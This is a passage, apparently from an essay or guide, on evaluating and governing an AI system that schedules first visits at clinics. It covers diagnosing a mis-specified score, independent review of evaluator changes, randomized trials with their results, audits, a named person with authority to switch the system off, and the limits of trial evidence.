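The group pauses the extension and first checks its data, since a change in how clinics record attendance could produce the same pattern. The records are sound, so the cause could be a weak search, a wrong score or a badly stated problem.

To tell these apart, experienced clerks make ten very different schedules by hand, all within the rules the system has to follow. The group works out each schedule's score and how many patients would be seen on time under it.

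| What the clerks' schedules show | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One beats the system on both measures | The search is too weak | More computing or a better model |
| One has a lower score but gets more patients seen on time | The score is wrong | A new evaluator |
| None gets more patients seen on time | The problem may be badly stated | Wider rules, tried one at a time |

The last result is the hardest to interpret, because the clerks may have missed a good schedule. If a good schedule becomes possible when the clerks are also allowed to book scans, for example, the rules were the obstacle. If no schedule works under any rules, the group may face what Moskowitz calls a missing capability.

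Here, three of the ten schedules get more patients seen on time than the system does, with slot use of only 88% to 90%. So the score is wrong, because it counts a routine check-up as much as an overdue first visit. The system has learned that patients rarely miss check-ups.

### Who may change the evaluator

The developers propose a new score that gives extra points for first visits before the doctor's date. Moskowitz advises separating the roles, so an analyst who doesn't report to the developers tests it on schedules they haven't seen, and a panel of doctors, clerks and patients decides whether to adopt it. The system's current schedules rank below several of the clerks' under the new score, so the change doesn't seem designed to favour the system.

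The share of patients seen on time is now part of the score, so the group can no longer use it as an independent check. Doctors under pressure could also improve the figure by setting later due dates. For its new audit measure, the group therefore has doctors from other clinics read patients' notes to see who got worse while waiting.

Some changes don't need to go to the panel. The FDA lets drug manufacturers agree in advance on which changes to a model they can make without asking first. The group could allow monthly retraining as long as the score and the safety limits stay the same. Any clinic should be able to go back to its clerks immediately without permission, but should need approval to return to the system. Changes can also come from outside. Mondaq notes that many medical devices run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may update at any time. A hospital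 should insist on advance notice of such updates and repeat at least the silent trial after a major one.

This arrangement depends on the panel's members reviewing proposals carefully, and a panel that receives thirty a month will probably start approving them unread.

### The group's decision

The new score effectively creates a new system, so the earlier results are now only weak evidence of how well it works. The developers repeat the silent trial. The group then draws lots again for the 200 clinics and restarts the six-month comparison. Many organisations will find this the hardest part of the plan to accept, because every improvement to a system makes some of the existing evidence for it out of date.

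This time, 86% of patients have their first visit on time with the system, compared with 78% with clerks. Emergency admissions are 9.8% with the system and 10.1% with clerks, and the true difference is probably between a fall of 1.7 percentage points and a rise of 1.1. The group decides to go on because even a rise of 1.1 points is below its limit of 2. It has good evidence that patients are seen sooner without a noticeable increase in emergencies, but it hasn't shown that earlier visits stop patients from getting worse.

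The group makes an exception for 20 clinics where patients need a scan before their first visit. The system made no difference there. That result has a margin of error of about 6 points because there were so few patients, but the doctors at those clinics also say that scans cause most of the delay. The system can't book scans, so the group stops using it at those clinics until the scanning department agrees to take part.

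Routine use depends on the audits continuing, and there is less experience with this stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. The group should at least name the person who can switch the system off, and give that person an audit budget from outside the project.

### Where the plan doesn't work

Some outcomes arrive too late to guide decisions about the system. If a school wants to know how lessons for seven-year-olds affect their lives at 30, a trial that starts in 2026 won't have results until 2049, long after the school has replaced the system. Even if the school assigns classes at random now, it will have to act on a proxy for more than twenty years, so it should prefer changes it can reverse.

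Other decisions happen only once. A government that asks an AI system whether to close its borders in a pandemic can't test the advice in a randomised trial. It can check the system's record on smaller questions, such as how many people each region's hospitals will admit next week. If the record is bad, the government has good reason to ignore the advice, but even an excellent record wouldn't be strong evidence about an event unlike any in it. The outcome wouldn't tell us much either, because even if the system is right that a policy has a 90% chance of working, the policy should still fail one time in ten.

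Finally, people may disagree about the goal. Double-booking gets more patients seen on time, but some then wait two hours in a crowded room, which is much worse for someone in pain or with small children. A trial can measure both effects, but it can't determine how many earlier appointments justify one long wait, so a patients' council could reasonably reject a system that passed every stage. The group should agree on who will decide this trade-off before the first results arrive, because afterwards everyone will know which answer favours their side.
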